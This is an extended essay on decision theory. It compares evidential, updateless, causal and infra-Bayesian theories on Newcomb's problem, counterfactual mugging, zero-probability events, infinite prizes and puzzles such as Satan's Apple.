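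score(a) = Σ P(w) U(w) + (1 − P(a)), summed over the worlds w in which the agent does a.

In a constructed version, going left while healthy is worth 0.5, going right while healthy is worth 1, and any outcome where the agent is damaged is worth 0. The agent thinks there is a 99% chance that it will go left while healthy and a 1% chance that a ray will send it right. Going left scores 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505 and going right scores 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 = 0.99, so the agent goes right. An act with probability zero gets the highest possible score of 1, whereas EDT's ratio would be undefined. As with playing chicken, an agent that becomes certain it will not do something has a reason to do it.

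This would be alarming if the unlikely act were launching nuclear weapons. Appel responds that the agent's hypothesis should contain at least one distribution for each act it might choose, instead of assigning a single probability to its own choice. The agent scores an act under every distribution and takes the worst result. A distribution in which the agent launches the weapons, with terrible consequences, then gives launching a low score, and the bonus for being unlikely disappears.

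With a set of distributions, the answer to the Cosmic Ray problem depends on what the agent believes about the ray:

- Suppose the set contains one distribution in which the agent certainly goes left in good health, and another in which it certainly goes right because of a ray. Going left scores 0.5 and going right scores 0. This describes a world where choosing the right-hand path really does bring the ray, so the agent should go left.
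- Suppose instead that the agent can intend either path, and that a ray reverses its choice 1% of the time. Going left scores 0.505 and going right scores 0.99, so the agent goes right.

Both answers are sensible, but they differ because of what someone assumed about the connection between the choice and the ray when writing down the set. The formula keeps a low probability from distorting the score, but like proof-based UDT, it does not determine what depends on the act.

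### Objections to worst-case reasoning

One could object that it is strange to choose actions by their worst case. The worst case may be nothing like what usually happens, and people do not choose a plan by asking how well it would turn out if they had a stroke in the next few seconds.

Kosoy replies that the agent has a prior over hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. For example, one hypothesis might put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent could learn that this hypothesis is reliable. In Kosoy's view, the theory is pessimistic only about things that are unknowable. A hypothesis on which disaster is certain whatever the agent does has no influence on which policy the agent chooses, because it lowers every policy's score by the same amount.

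This reply depends on having suitable hypotheses. Suppose an agent has no probabilities at all for whether a meteor is about to hit, and saying goodbye to its family would be worth something if one were. It might spend most of its time saying goodbye. It can avoid this by giving most of its prior probability to a hypothesis on which a meteor is very unlikely, but then the choice of prior matters a great deal, as it does for an ordinary Bayesian.

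An agent that planned for the best case would also take one box in Newcomb's problem if false predictions led to infinite punishment instead of infinite reward, so the problem does not require pessimism either. Kosoy accepts this but prefers planning for the worst case because it provides a guarantee. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true and the agent can learn it, then in the long run the agent will do at least as well as that hypothesis implies, whereas planning for the best case offers nothing comparable.

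Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the closed box may contain $10 and the open box contains $1. The agent takes only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and both boxes when it is below, which is the best policy in each case. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and made the outcome depend directly on its policy, without using Nirvana. The experiment shows that their program handles a policy-dependent problem correctly, but it does not test whether an agent can learn to treat false predictions as impossible.

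Aryal and colleagues' other experiments measure how much reward an agent loses by being pessimistic. In one, a machine has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents do. The paper reports each agent's regret, meaning how much less reward it earns than an agent that knows which world it is in.

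When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well, but one whose prior assigned a 1% probability to risky worlds had a median regret of about 610 and suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

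## Where updateless and evidential theory recommend different acts

EDT and UDT recommend opposite acts in counterfactual mugging, even though every payoff is finite and every branch has a positive probability. Null events and infinite prizes create new disagreements and, depending on how the agent treats 0 × ∞, remove others. Three constructed cases, A, B and C, show how this happens. Unless stated otherwise, the predictors are perfect, a dollar is worth one unit of utility, and UDT means the version that conditions on the policy.

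### EDT's verdict in transparent Newcomb

*Functional Decision Theory* describes a version of transparent Newcomb in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. The main box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the second box holds $1,000. An EDT agent that sees the million compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, so it takes both. The predictor's accuracy does not affect this comparison, because the agent can see what the predictor did.

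UDT compares policies using the probabilities from before anyone looked in the box. Suppose the agent takes both boxes whenever it finds the main one empty. A policy of taking only the main box when it is full is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. A policy of taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so UDT takes only the main box when it is full.

People who take one box in the ordinary problem may therefore not be following EDT. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes an undergraduate class in which many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent.

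An EDT agent that knew what was coming would pay for a blindfold, because without seeing the box it would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem and take one box. On the figures above, a blindfold that the predictor knows about is worth up to 990,000 − 11,000 = $979,000. The agent could also commit itself to taking one box, but *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that it would have to understand the whole situation and get the chance to commit before learning what the boxes contain. Schwarz adds that an agent bound in this way makes no decision when it reaches the boxes and only carries out a plan. If the agent does make a choice there, EDT still recommends taking both.

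That verdict is less certain if the predictor is perfect. Seeing a full box and taking both then has probability zero, so EDT's ratio is undefined for that act. *Functional Decision Theory* defines EDT to skip acts with probability zero. This leaves only one-boxing, so EDT agrees with UDT.

A Popper function would let EDT score the skipped act, but the score depends on what the agent would conclude if it saw a full box and took both boxes. If it would conclude that the predictor had made her first mistake, taking both is worth $1,001,000 and EDT takes both. If it would conclude that it had misseen the main box, which was really empty, taking both is worth $1,000 and EDT takes one. The rules for Popper functions allow either conclusion. So even when all the prizes are finite, whether EDT and UDT disagree can depend on how EDT handles a null event.

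### Case A: an infinite prize after a null observation

Cases A and B come from changing the probabilities in counterfactual mugging. The agent is in a branch with prior probability p and can give up c units there. A predictor gives it R units in the other branch if it would give up the c units in this one. A UDT agent gives them up when (1 − p)R is more than pc. An EDT agent has updated on being in this branch, so it keeps them whatever R is. In the original problem, p is a half, c is 100 and R is 10,000.

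Case A is the earlier button problem with an infinite reward, so the agent's branch has probability zero. The dart has landed exactly on q, and the agent may take an infinite prize. If the dart had landed anywhere else, the predictor would have paid the agent $1 if the agent would decline the prize at q.

If conditional probabilities are defined only by the ratio formula, EDT makes no recommendation. If they are primitive, EDT recommends taking the prize, even if the prize is one cent.

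Under the zero convention, UDT recommends declining. An agent that sees q and follows this advice gives up an infinite prize for a dollar it already knows it won't receive.

If q has infinitesimal probability 1/H and the prize is worth kH, UDT recommends taking it when k is at least 1. If q has a positive real probability and the prize is worth plain ∞, UDT recommends taking it however small that probability is.

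Suppose the predictor is imperfect and judges the agent correctly with probability r. The ordinary branch is then worth r to an agent that would decline the prize and 1 − r to one that would take it, so UDT takes the prize when k is more than about 2r − 1. At an accuracy of 60%, k only has to exceed about 0.2. Under the zero convention, though, UDT declines the infinite prize whenever the predictor is even slightly better than chance (r > 1/2).

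UDT's answer also depends on what the predictor rewards, which makes no difference to EDT. In a scenario that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the box for people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing for people who would take one. Schwarz sees no reason to think this more far-fetched than the original. If Case A is reversed in a similar way, so that the predictor pays $1 to agents who *would* take the prize at q, UDT takes the prize under every convention. If the agent thinks the two kinds of predictor are equally likely, the expected payments cancel, so UDT is indifferent about the prize under the zero convention.

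If an EDT agent that uses the zero convention could decide before the throw, it would decline, as UDT recommends. At that point declining is worth a dollar and the prize is worth nothing, so the agent would pay up to $1 to bind itself to decline, even though it would want the prize after seeing q.

The EDT agent loses the dollar with probability 1, but in the one case where it doesn't, it gains an infinite prize, so the loss isn't guaranteed. There is also a more general objection to counting this against EDT. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept even though together they guarantee a loss, and Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases. They present six puzzles about infinite decisions and say that none has a universally accepted solution.

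### Case B: an infinite prize in a branch that did not happen

In Case B, the *other* branch is null. A predictor gives the agent an infinite prize if the dart hits q and the agent would pay $100 at every other reading. The dart has landed somewhere else, and the predictor asks for the $100.

The dart misses q with probability 1, so an EDT agent can condition on the miss using the ordinary ratio formula. Paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so EDT recommends refusing. This holds on any account of null events or infinite utility, because the agent knows that the dart missed.

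Under the zero convention, UDT refuses too, since paying scores 0 × ∞ − 100 = −100. With infinitesimals, paying scores

(1/H) × kH − 100(1 − 1/H) = k − 100 + 100/H,

so UDT pays if k is at least 100. If q has a positive real probability and the prize is worth plain ∞, UDT pays whatever the predictor asks for. An agent that had given q a chance of one in a googol would hand over its life savings because of a branch that it knows did not happen.

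UDT needs a larger k to pay when the predictor is imperfect, because an agent that would refuse still has some chance of the prize. If the predictor is right with probability r, UDT pays only when (2r − 1)k is more than about 100. At 90% accuracy, k has to exceed 125, and at 50.5% it has to exceed 10,000. This second threshold matches the original counterfactual mugging, where the prize is $10,000 and UDT pays only if Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

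With plain ∞ and a positive real probability, any chance of a wrong prediction produces one of Hájek's ties. Paying and refusing both have a positive chance of an infinite prize, so both have an expected utility of ∞.

Some people already find UDT's advice hard to accept when the other branch had a 50% chance. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers an agent that faces counterfactual mugging every week forever, with one coin toss settling all the rounds. An agent following UDT keeps paying, because choosing once between paying and refusing has the same structure as choosing a general policy. The post then replaces the coin with a digit of a number's binary expansion, and asks whether the digit's other value still feels "just as real" or whether the agent is wasting money on a world that doesn't exist.

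Case B makes this worse because the other branch had probability zero from the start. In a repeated version, UDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor pays out. If the null branch brings kH for each week in which the agent would pay, UDT recommends paying every week when k is at least 100. If it brings a single prize of kH to agents that would pay every week, n weeks cost $100n, so UDT recommends paying only when k is at least 100n. With a single prize and infinitely many weeks, no real value of k is large enough.

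### Case C: an infinite prize after an act the agent is sure not to do

Case C has no predictor and nothing to observe. The agent can take $1 or an infinite prize, and is certain it will take the dollar.

Taking the prize is therefore both a null act and a null policy. EDT and UDT can each assign an expected utility to taking the dollar but not to taking the prize, so neither theory recommends either act, whatever value one gives 0 × ∞.

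If EDT skips acts with probability zero, as in *Functional Decision Theory*, the agent takes the dollar, just as it was certain it would. The infinite prize is not from that paper, which keeps utilities bounded so that every score is finite. The paper credits Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that suitably extreme priors can lead an EDT agent to do anything, whatever else it knows about the world.

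The skipping rule can also lead to good choices by accident. In XOR blackmail, where EDT normally pays the blackmailer, an EDT agent that is certain it won't pay never considers paying, so it refuses. The philosopher James Joyce, cited in *Functional Decision Theory*, objects to defending EDT this way. He argues that if EDT does well only when somebody else works out the best act and convinces the agent that it will choose that act, EDT isn't the correct theory of rational choice.

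If the missing conditional probabilities are defined, both theories recommend taking the prize. A Popper function can make the prize certain given the act of taking it. If the act instead has an infinitesimal probability, that probability cancels in the ratio and the prize counts at full value. This holds for both UDT and EDT because they condition on the same event.

The version of UDT that uses counterfactuals recommends taking the prize without any of this, provided it specifies what would happen if the agent took it. Case C therefore separates theories that use conditioning from theories that use counterfactuals. It doesn't test the main difference between EDT and UDT, which is whether the agent chooses before or after an observation.

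### The verdicts together

In the table, the agent gives both policies a positive probability in Cases A and B. The Popper function in the second row makes the prize certain given the act that leads to it.

| Treatment of null events and infinity | Case A: take the prize at q? | Case B: pay the $100? | Case C: take the prize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio only, 0 × ∞ = 0 | EDT silent, UDT declines | Both refuse | Both silent |
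| Primitive conditional probabilities, 0 × ∞ = 0 | **EDT takes, UDT declines** | Both refuse | Both take |
| Infinitesimal weights, k below 1 | **EDT takes, UDT declines** | Both refuse | Both take |
| Infinitesimal weights, k at least 1 but below 100 | Both take | Both refuse | Both take |
| Infinitesimal weights, k at least 100 | Both take | **EDT refuses, UDT pays** | Both take |
| Positive real probabilities, prize worth ∞ | Both take | **EDT refuses, UDT pays** | Both take |

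Replacing the zero convention with large enough infinitesimal weights removes the disagreement in Case A and creates one in Case B. Once EDT can condition on q, its recommendations in these two cases don't change. They depend only on the branch the agent is in, so the infinite prize counts in full in Case A and not at all in Case B. UDT's recommendation in both cases depends on whether a prize in a null branch is worth more than a finite amount in the ordinary one. It never is under the zero convention, but it is in both cases when k is large enough.

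Whether a moderate k reconciles the theories, as it seems to in the middle rows, depends on the stakes. Let a be the number of dollars the ordinary branch is worth in Case A, and b the number it costs in Case B. The theories disagree in Case A when k is below a, and in Case B when k is at least b. With a = 1 and b = 100, they agree in both cases when k is at least 1 but below 100. If a and b are equal, they disagree in exactly one case for every k. With a = 100 and b = 1, they disagree in both when k is 50.

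The same pattern appears with finite numbers. If q has a probability of one in a million and the prize is k million dollars, the thresholds stay at about 1 and 100. In this finite version, we can calculate k from the probability and the prize. With a null event and an infinite prize, ordinary probability theory gives only a probability of zero, so the agent has to get k from somewhere else. I think this is the main way infinity changes the dispute between EDT and UDT. The two theories still disagree for the usual reason, but where they disagree now depends on k, which nobody has a good way to choose.

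### Opposite advice, indifference and silence

The theories recommend opposite acts only in the four bold cells. In the first row, EDT makes no recommendation in Case A. This doesn't conflict with UDT's recommendation, because an undefined score is compatible with either act. Once a Popper function supplies the missing conditional probabilities, EDT disagrees with UDT in Case A and agrees with it in Case C, so the lack of a recommendation is a poor guide to what a repaired theory would recommend.

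UDT can also be indifferent where EDT is not. Suppose we remove the predictor from Case A, so that the agent sees q and can take the infinite prize at no cost. EDT with a Popper function recommends taking it. Under the zero convention, UDT scores both policies at zero and permits either. Declining would be very strange, but UDT doesn't recommend it, and a dominance tie-breaker would be enough to make the agent take the prize. The tie-breaker has no effect in Case A itself, because declining scores a full dollar higher there.

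Infinite prizes can also make both theories indifferent where they would otherwise give opposite advice. In a constructed version of transparent Newcomb, the main box holds an infinite prize and the predictor is 99% accurate. With plain ∞, an EDT agent that sees the prize compares ∞ with ∞ + 1,000, which are equal. Under UDT, the comparison is between 0.99 × ∞ and 0.01 × ∞, which are also equal because both are infinite, and the finite amounts make no difference.

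The disagreement seems to disappear only because plain ∞ can't represent the differences in value that the theories disagree about. If the prize is worth kH instead, the original conflict returns. EDT prefers both boxes by $1,000, while UDT prefers one box by 0.98kH − 990, which is infinite.

### Is the Nirvana device EDT in disguise?

Infra-Bayesianism complicates the comparison because it takes one box in Newcomb's problem through reasoning that looks evidential. One reader, commenting on an introduction by Thomas Larsen (dated May 2022 on the index page *Infra-Bayesianism*), thought the Nirvana trick was just EDT with no credence in false predictions.

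Larsen agreed that EDT and the infra-Bayesian agent match exactly in Newcomb's problem but said that they differ in counterfactual mugging, where EDT refuses to pay and the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

The reader is roughly right about the device, and Larsen is right about the theory as a whole. An EDT agent that removed false predictions would still consider only the tails branch, whereas the infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of the heads branch. The closer comparison is with a version of UDT that conditions on the policy and gives no credence to false predictions.

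Even that comparison fails when a false prediction would never be revealed. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, an agent that gave no credence to false predictions would expect the full prize from one-boxing when the box is full. The Nirvana device gives this result only with surmeasures.

Case A has the same feature. The original theory doesn't cover the dartboard screen, so we can replace the dart with a lamp that turns red with probability zero and otherwise turns green. If the lamp is red, the agent may take a finite prize. If it is green, the predictor pays $1 to an agent that would decline the prize on red. A false prediction could be discovered only on red. With ordinary measures, in the worst case, therefore, the predictor expects the agent to take the prize, whichever policy the agent has, and pays nothing on green, so the two policies tie at zero.

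Surmeasures remove the false predictions. Declining is then worth the dollar and taking the prize is worth nothing, so the agent declines, as UDT does under the zero convention.

The infra-Bayesian update also gives this answer after the lamp has turned red, where EDT's ratio would be 0/0. Suppose the hypothesis directly lists what happens under each policy. On seeing red, the agent removes the green outcomes but adds their value to the constant it keeps for branches that did not happen. That constant includes the dollar if the agent's policy is to decline, but not if it is to take the prize. The prize has measure zero and adds nothing. Declining therefore still has the higher value, and the agent has no reason to abandon its plan. The two choices would tie without the predictor, which makes the green branch depend on what the agent does on red.

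None of this extends easily to a real infinite prize. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of the original posts on the theory, uses utilities between 0 and 1 for everything except Nirvana. Its update also discards any measure that gives Nirvana a positive probability in a branch the observation has ruled out, because otherwise the constant for that branch would become infinite. In Case B, the observation has ruled out the branch with the infinite prize. If that branch had any positive probability, the constant for paying would be infinite, which the theory as written cannot represent.

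## Whether to evaluate whole policies or single acts

At q in Case A, an EDT agent with primitive conditional probabilities takes the infinite prize, while a UDT agent that uses the zero convention declines it. Some people who work on these theories doubt that this is a real disagreement. An EDT agent chooses the best act given what it knows now, while a UDT agent chooses the best policy given what it knew at the start. The best policy can include an act that isn't the best one available when the agent performs it.

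One view reconciles EDT and UDT by treating UDT as EDT's standard applied to policies. This fits the fact that EDT and the version of UDT that conditions on the policy give the same scores when there is nothing to observe before choosing. Some who hold this view think that evaluating acts and evaluating policies are separate subjects, each with its own correct theory.

But the agent at q must either take the prize or decline it. Learning that taking it is the best act and that declining it belongs to the best policy doesn't tell the agent which to do. Someone who holds the reconciling view could add that an agent in the middle of a problem should follow the score for acts, but UDT's defenders deny this.

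### Judging a theory by how its agents fare

Some defenders of UDT think the reconciling view defines a decision problem too narrowly. That view treats a problem as a single moment, consisting of an agent's beliefs, preferences and available acts, and treats a theory as a way to recommend an act for that moment. These defenders think of a theory as a designer would, as a procedure to install in an agent. For them, a decision problem maps the whole procedure to an outcome. The procedure may run more than once within a problem, for example when a predictor simulates the agent and again when the agent faces the boxes. They judge the better procedure to be the one with the higher average utility.

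They argue that only this wider definition can show when an agent could never face a problem as described. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking. But if every CDT agent smokes and knows this, such an agent learns nothing from smoking about whether it has the lesion, so the story's statistics are either false or don't apply to it. This mismatch appears only when one considers what happens to CDT agents in general, because an agent's beliefs at the moment of choice can be coherent.

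It seems unfair to give an agent false statistics and then blame it for a bad choice. The defenders therefore ask whether a problem is calibrated for a procedure, meaning that the beliefs it supplies match what really happens when an agent uses that procedure. They consider two versions of this condition:

- In the looser version, the agent's beliefs must match the statistics for whatever it observes, but a predictor may also ask what the agent would do after an observation that never really occurs.
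- In the stricter version, the agent's beliefs must be accurate every time the problem consults it, even inside a simulation. A simulated agent can then believe only that the box *appears* to be full, and it has to allow for the possibility that it is in a simulation.

The stricter version favours agents that update, because they already have the information they need to choose well. The defenders lean towards the looser version because it seems to cover more problems. If we accept the looser version and judge procedures by their average results, one-boxing is better in transparent Newcomb and paying is better in counterfactual mugging. EDT and UDT are then competing answers to the question of which procedure to install.

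The argument depends on its measure of success, which averages over everything that might have happened. UDT already uses that standard, so a supporter of EDT can reply that an agent should be judged by how well it chooses given what it knows. The defenders also acknowledge a drawback of UDT, which is that it needs a prior that the problem doesn't supply at the moment of choice, whereas EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis rejected a requirement like calibration because he wanted decision theory to advise agents who are somewhat irrational, especially about themselves.

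Null events make it harder to compare the results of EDT and UDT. If an agent's procedure always rejects an act, calibrated beliefs give that act probability zero, so EDT's ratio for it is undefined. Calibration is also unclear at q, because a zero-probability reading has no statistics for the agent's beliefs to match. If the stakes are finite and no predictor is involved, what the agent does at q also has no effect on its average result.

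The same defenders also argue that a good theory shouldn't set an agent's decisions against one another, because the parts of an agent serve shared purposes, as an animal's heart, teeth and habits do. EDT sets decisions against one another in transparent Newcomb, where the agent would pay for a blindfold to stop itself from acting on what it would see.

This argument doesn't always favour UDT. Someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging may care only about money in the real world, and which world is real depends on how the coin landed. UDT's defenders suggest treating the outcome of the coin toss as part of the agent's uncertainty about its own values, which would make refusing permissible. An agent should then update on everything if every fact bears on its values in this way, and follow UDT if its values are completely settled. The proposal is not fully worked out, but it would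 make the dispute partly about what the agent cares about.

### Conditioning on a conditional

One theory partway between EDT and UDT keeps the prior, as UDT does, but evaluates one act at a time. After observing *o*, the agent conditions on "if I observe *o*, I do *a*" without conditioning on *o* itself.

This requires deciding what the conditional means. In formal logic, "if *o*, then *a*" is true whenever *o* is false, so it rules out only the worlds where the agent observes *o* and does something else. Suppose there are two equally likely observations and two equally likely acts, and the act is independent of the observation. Then there are four worlds, each with probability ¼. Conditioning on "if *o*, then *a*" removes one of them and leaves three with probability ⅓ each. The probability of *o* falls from ½ to ⅓, although choosing an act shouldn't make the observation less likely.

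A better method makes the act certain given *o* but keeps the probability of *o* fixed. The world with *o* and *a* then has probability ½, and the two worlds without *o* keep ¼ each. Formally, the agent finds the distribution Q with Q(*a* | *o*) = *x* that is closest to the prior P, meaning that it minimizes the sum of P log(P/Q) over all worlds. The agent then lets *x* approach 1. The limit is necessary because the sum is infinite at *x* = 1 if P gives any other act after *o* positive probability.

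Even this better method has trouble with predictors. In a constructed version of counterfactual mugging, the agent is equally likely, under its prior, to be someone who would pay or someone who would refuse, and Omega always knows which.

| World | Prior | Given "if tails, I pay" | Given "if tails, I refuse" | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, agent pays | ¼ | ½ | 0 | −$100 |
| Tails, agent refuses | ¼ | 0 | ½ | $0 |
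| Heads, agent would have paid | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | $10,000 |
| Heads, agent would have refused | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | $0 |

Paying scores −$50 + $2,500 = $2,450 and refusing scores $2,500, so the agent refuses, even though it hasn't updated on tails. The conditional "if the coin lands tails, the agent pays" is trivially true in both heads worlds, so supposing it doesn't make Omega any more likely to reward the agent on heads.

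One remedy is to apply the conditional to every copy of the agent, including the one Omega simulates. The simulated copy sees tails even when the real coin lands heads, so the conditional now affects the reward. Paying scores $4,950 and refusing scores $0, the same as in UDT. But this remedy requires the agent to know in advance where all its copies are.

If *o* has probability zero, the conditional is almost always trivially true. In Case A, "if q appears, I take the prize" and "if q appears, I decline" both have probability 1 before the throw. Conditioning on an event with probability 1 changes nothing, so under the zero convention the two acts tie, however large the prize. If q has infinitesimal probability 1/H and the prize is worth kH, taking it is better by k, so the agent takes it for any positive k. UDT recommends taking it only if k is at least 1, because it also counts the dollar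 the predictor would otherwise pay. Including the predictor's simulated copy makes the variant count that dollar too, so it agrees with UDT.

### Outcomes and inputs that cannot occur

Another approach is to ask which outcomes should count. Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, observes that people on both sides of Newcomb's problem consider their own answer obvious. The principle in the title is that impossible outcomes should not influence a choice. If the predictor is perfect, nobody can take one box and find it empty, or take both and find the million. The remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the principle favours taking one.

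Whether an outcome counts as impossible depends on when the agent is asked. In counterfactual mugging, the $10,000 becomes impossible only when the coin lands tails. One could restrict the principle to outcomes that are impossible when the agent makes its decision. An agent that decides after seeing tails would ignore the $10,000 and refuse to pay, whereas one that chooses a policy before the toss would count it. Applying the principle therefore requires first settling whether to evaluate policies or acts.

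UDT continues to weight worlds by their prior probabilities even after the agent has learned that they aren't actual. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers extending this to logically impossible worlds. The agent would start with a "logical prior" over mathematical statements and would keep caring about worlds where a statement is true, even after finding that the statement is false.

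Oesterheld's principle doesn't justify ignoring null events, because they are possible. Before the throw in Case A, the prize at q is a possible outcome, so only the zero convention gives it no weight. After q has appeared, the predictor's dollar is impossible.

An agent can also have a definite response to a situation it could never be in. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver who is a perfect predictor finds someone stranded in a desert. The driver gives a lift only to people who will pay on reaching town. A hitchhiker who would never pay will never reach town, so supposing that this person is in town leads to a contradiction.

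One could give the driver a small chance of error, say one in 10,000, so that even someone who never pays might reach town. But a hitchhiker might reasonably behave differently with a fallible driver. Another proposal is to distinguish the situation from the input that represents it. All impossible situations are logically equivalent, but a program can still respond differently to the inputs that represent them. Even if the program can never be in town, someone can feed it the data it would receive there and see what it returns. If it returns "don't pay", the driver can leave it in the desert.

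This is close to Wei Dai's original formulation of UDT, in which a program maps inputs to outputs. It also shows why an agent shouldn't assume its situation is possible just because it seems to be in it. The agent might be a simulation responding to an impossible input, and its response could affect what a predictor does in the real world.

An input can likewise have probability zero. The predictor in Case A can find out what the agent would do at q by giving the agent that reading, without waiting for the dart to land there. The agent's choice at q therefore has a consequence elsewhere, but this doesn't determine how much weight the infinite prize should get.

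### Rational choices that add up to a disaster

The case for choosing by policy looks strongest when a series of sensible choices leads to a bad result. Arntzenius and colleagues describe such a case, called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, so that the offers end in a finite time. She may keep any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden.

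Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) gives a numerical version in which the first piece is worth ½ a unit, the second ¼, the third ⅛, and so on, and expulsion is worth −10 units.

1. Suppose Eve will take only finitely many of the other pieces. Taking the first one won't get her expelled, and it adds ½.
2. Suppose she will take infinitely many of the others. She will be expelled anyway, and the first piece still adds ½.
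3. If her choice has no bearing on her other choices, she should therefore take the first piece.
4. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

She would have had 0 if she had refused everything and almost 1 if she had stopped after 100 pieces. Every step follows from the assumptions, and all the payoffs are finite.

When Eve can choose a whole plan at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think she should compare plans instead of pieces. But no plan is best, because taking the first N pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ᴺ and taking one more is always better. UDT's rule of choosing the highest-scoring policy therefore selects nothing. Meacham handles such cases by permitting any option whose score is close enough to the upper limit.

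Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rationally required to take every piece if she can't commit irrevocably to a future course of action and her choices don't influence one another. They consider her unable to bind herself in this way, but not irrational, because each choice is rational and a person only ever faces individual choices.

Their argument uses CDT, and an EDT agent might not take every piece. They imagine a different adviser deciding on each piece, each in a separate cubicle. If adviser 37 thinks the others reason similarly, then refusing piece 37 is evidence that they will refuse too. This is a reason to refuse under EDT but not under CDT. In Meacham's version, Eve regards her choices as evidentially as well as causally independent, so EDT also leads her to take every piece.

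Binding also has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with observing that tiny independent chances of failure can defeat it. Suppose Eve commits to stopping after a million pieces but has a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece. With infinitely many offers, she will accept infinitely many of them with probability 1. Her plan is worth almost 1 if she never slips, but about −9 if she has a fixed chance of slipping at each offer, however small. Taking the limit as that chance shrinks to zero therefore gives the wrong value for the plan.

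Another of their puzzles involves null observations. Gretel throws a dart at a square board, and a vertical strip covers a third of it. The strip contains as many vertical lines as there are points outside it, so we can divide the whole board into pairs, each made up of one line and one outside point. If Gretel learns which pair the dart hit, she would naturally think it more likely that the dart hit the line than the point. Suppose her probability for the strip then rises to ⅔, whichever pair she learns about. Each pair has probability zero, so these conditional probabilities must be primitive.

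Before she learns the pair, Gretel can accept a bet that pays her $2 if the dart is outside the strip and costs her $3 if it is inside. This bet is worth ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 3, or about 33 cents. After she learns the pair, she can accept a second bet that pays her $2 if the dart is inside the strip and costs her $3 if it is outside, which is also worth about 33 cents by her new probabilities. If she accepts both, she loses $1 wherever the dart landed.

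UDT avoids the loss in this puzzle by declining the second bet. Under the prior, accepting both bets scores −$1, while accepting only the first scores about 33 cents. This is good evidence for choosing by policy, because the loss comes from the same kind of conditional probability that lets EDT take the prize at q. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that anyone who blames the loss on primitive conditional probabilities and rejects them has to explain how Gretel should update when she learns something that had probability zero.

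UDT's advice also depends on evaluating the policy as a whole. Accepting the second bet after just one particular pair would not change the policy's score, because that pair has probability zero. If UDT evaluated each pair separately, it would permit accepting the bet after every pair.

### Whether an inability to bind excuses a theory

Meacham objects to the Binding Principle, his name for the view that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves in advance. Under this principle, taking both boxes in transparent Newcomb wouldn't count against EDT, because an EDT agent that could bind itself early enough would commit to taking only one. Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that someone who can make this commitment before the prediction should do so.

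The excuse would also apply to a finite case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose. EDT prefers the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Over the ten games, always betting on the Red Sox has an expected loss of $7, while always betting on the Yankees has an expected gain of $7. An EDT agent that could bind itself before hearing the predictions would bet on the Yankees.

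Meacham's objection is that an agent who can bind itself faces a different problem, with extra options. Doing well there doesn't make a bad recommendation acceptable in the original problem. The inability to bind would be a good excuse if no theory could do better without it, but some theories can. He describes "cohesive decision theory", which scores a complete strategy S by

Σ P₀(w if S) U(w), summed over all worlds w,

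where P₀ is the agent's initial probability distribution. The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes. The evidential version closely resembles the version of UDT that conditions on the policy. In Satan's Apple, it permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces, though it doesn't require her to.

One objection is that an agent should rely on its current beliefs, not its initial ones. Meacham replies that this begs the question if it assumes that rational choice means maximising expected utility by current beliefs. He adds that current beliefs still matter, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. He prefers to interpret the initial probabilities as those the agent should have with no evidence.

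Choosing a strategy as though one will follow it can also be dangerous. In one of Meacham's examples, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. EDT recommends staying home because she expects to drink if she goes.

The recommendation is also only as good as the prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to being in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. An agent with this prior would refuse counterfactual muggings even on Earth, where it will never meet the lizards, because refusing is part of the policy they reward. In a constructed extension, the lizards' reward is worth plain ∞ and Lizard World has a prior probability of only one in a googol. A UDT agent on Earth would still follow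 the lizards' wishes if it otherwise had no chance of the reward, whereas an EDT agent that was certain it was on Earth would ignore them.

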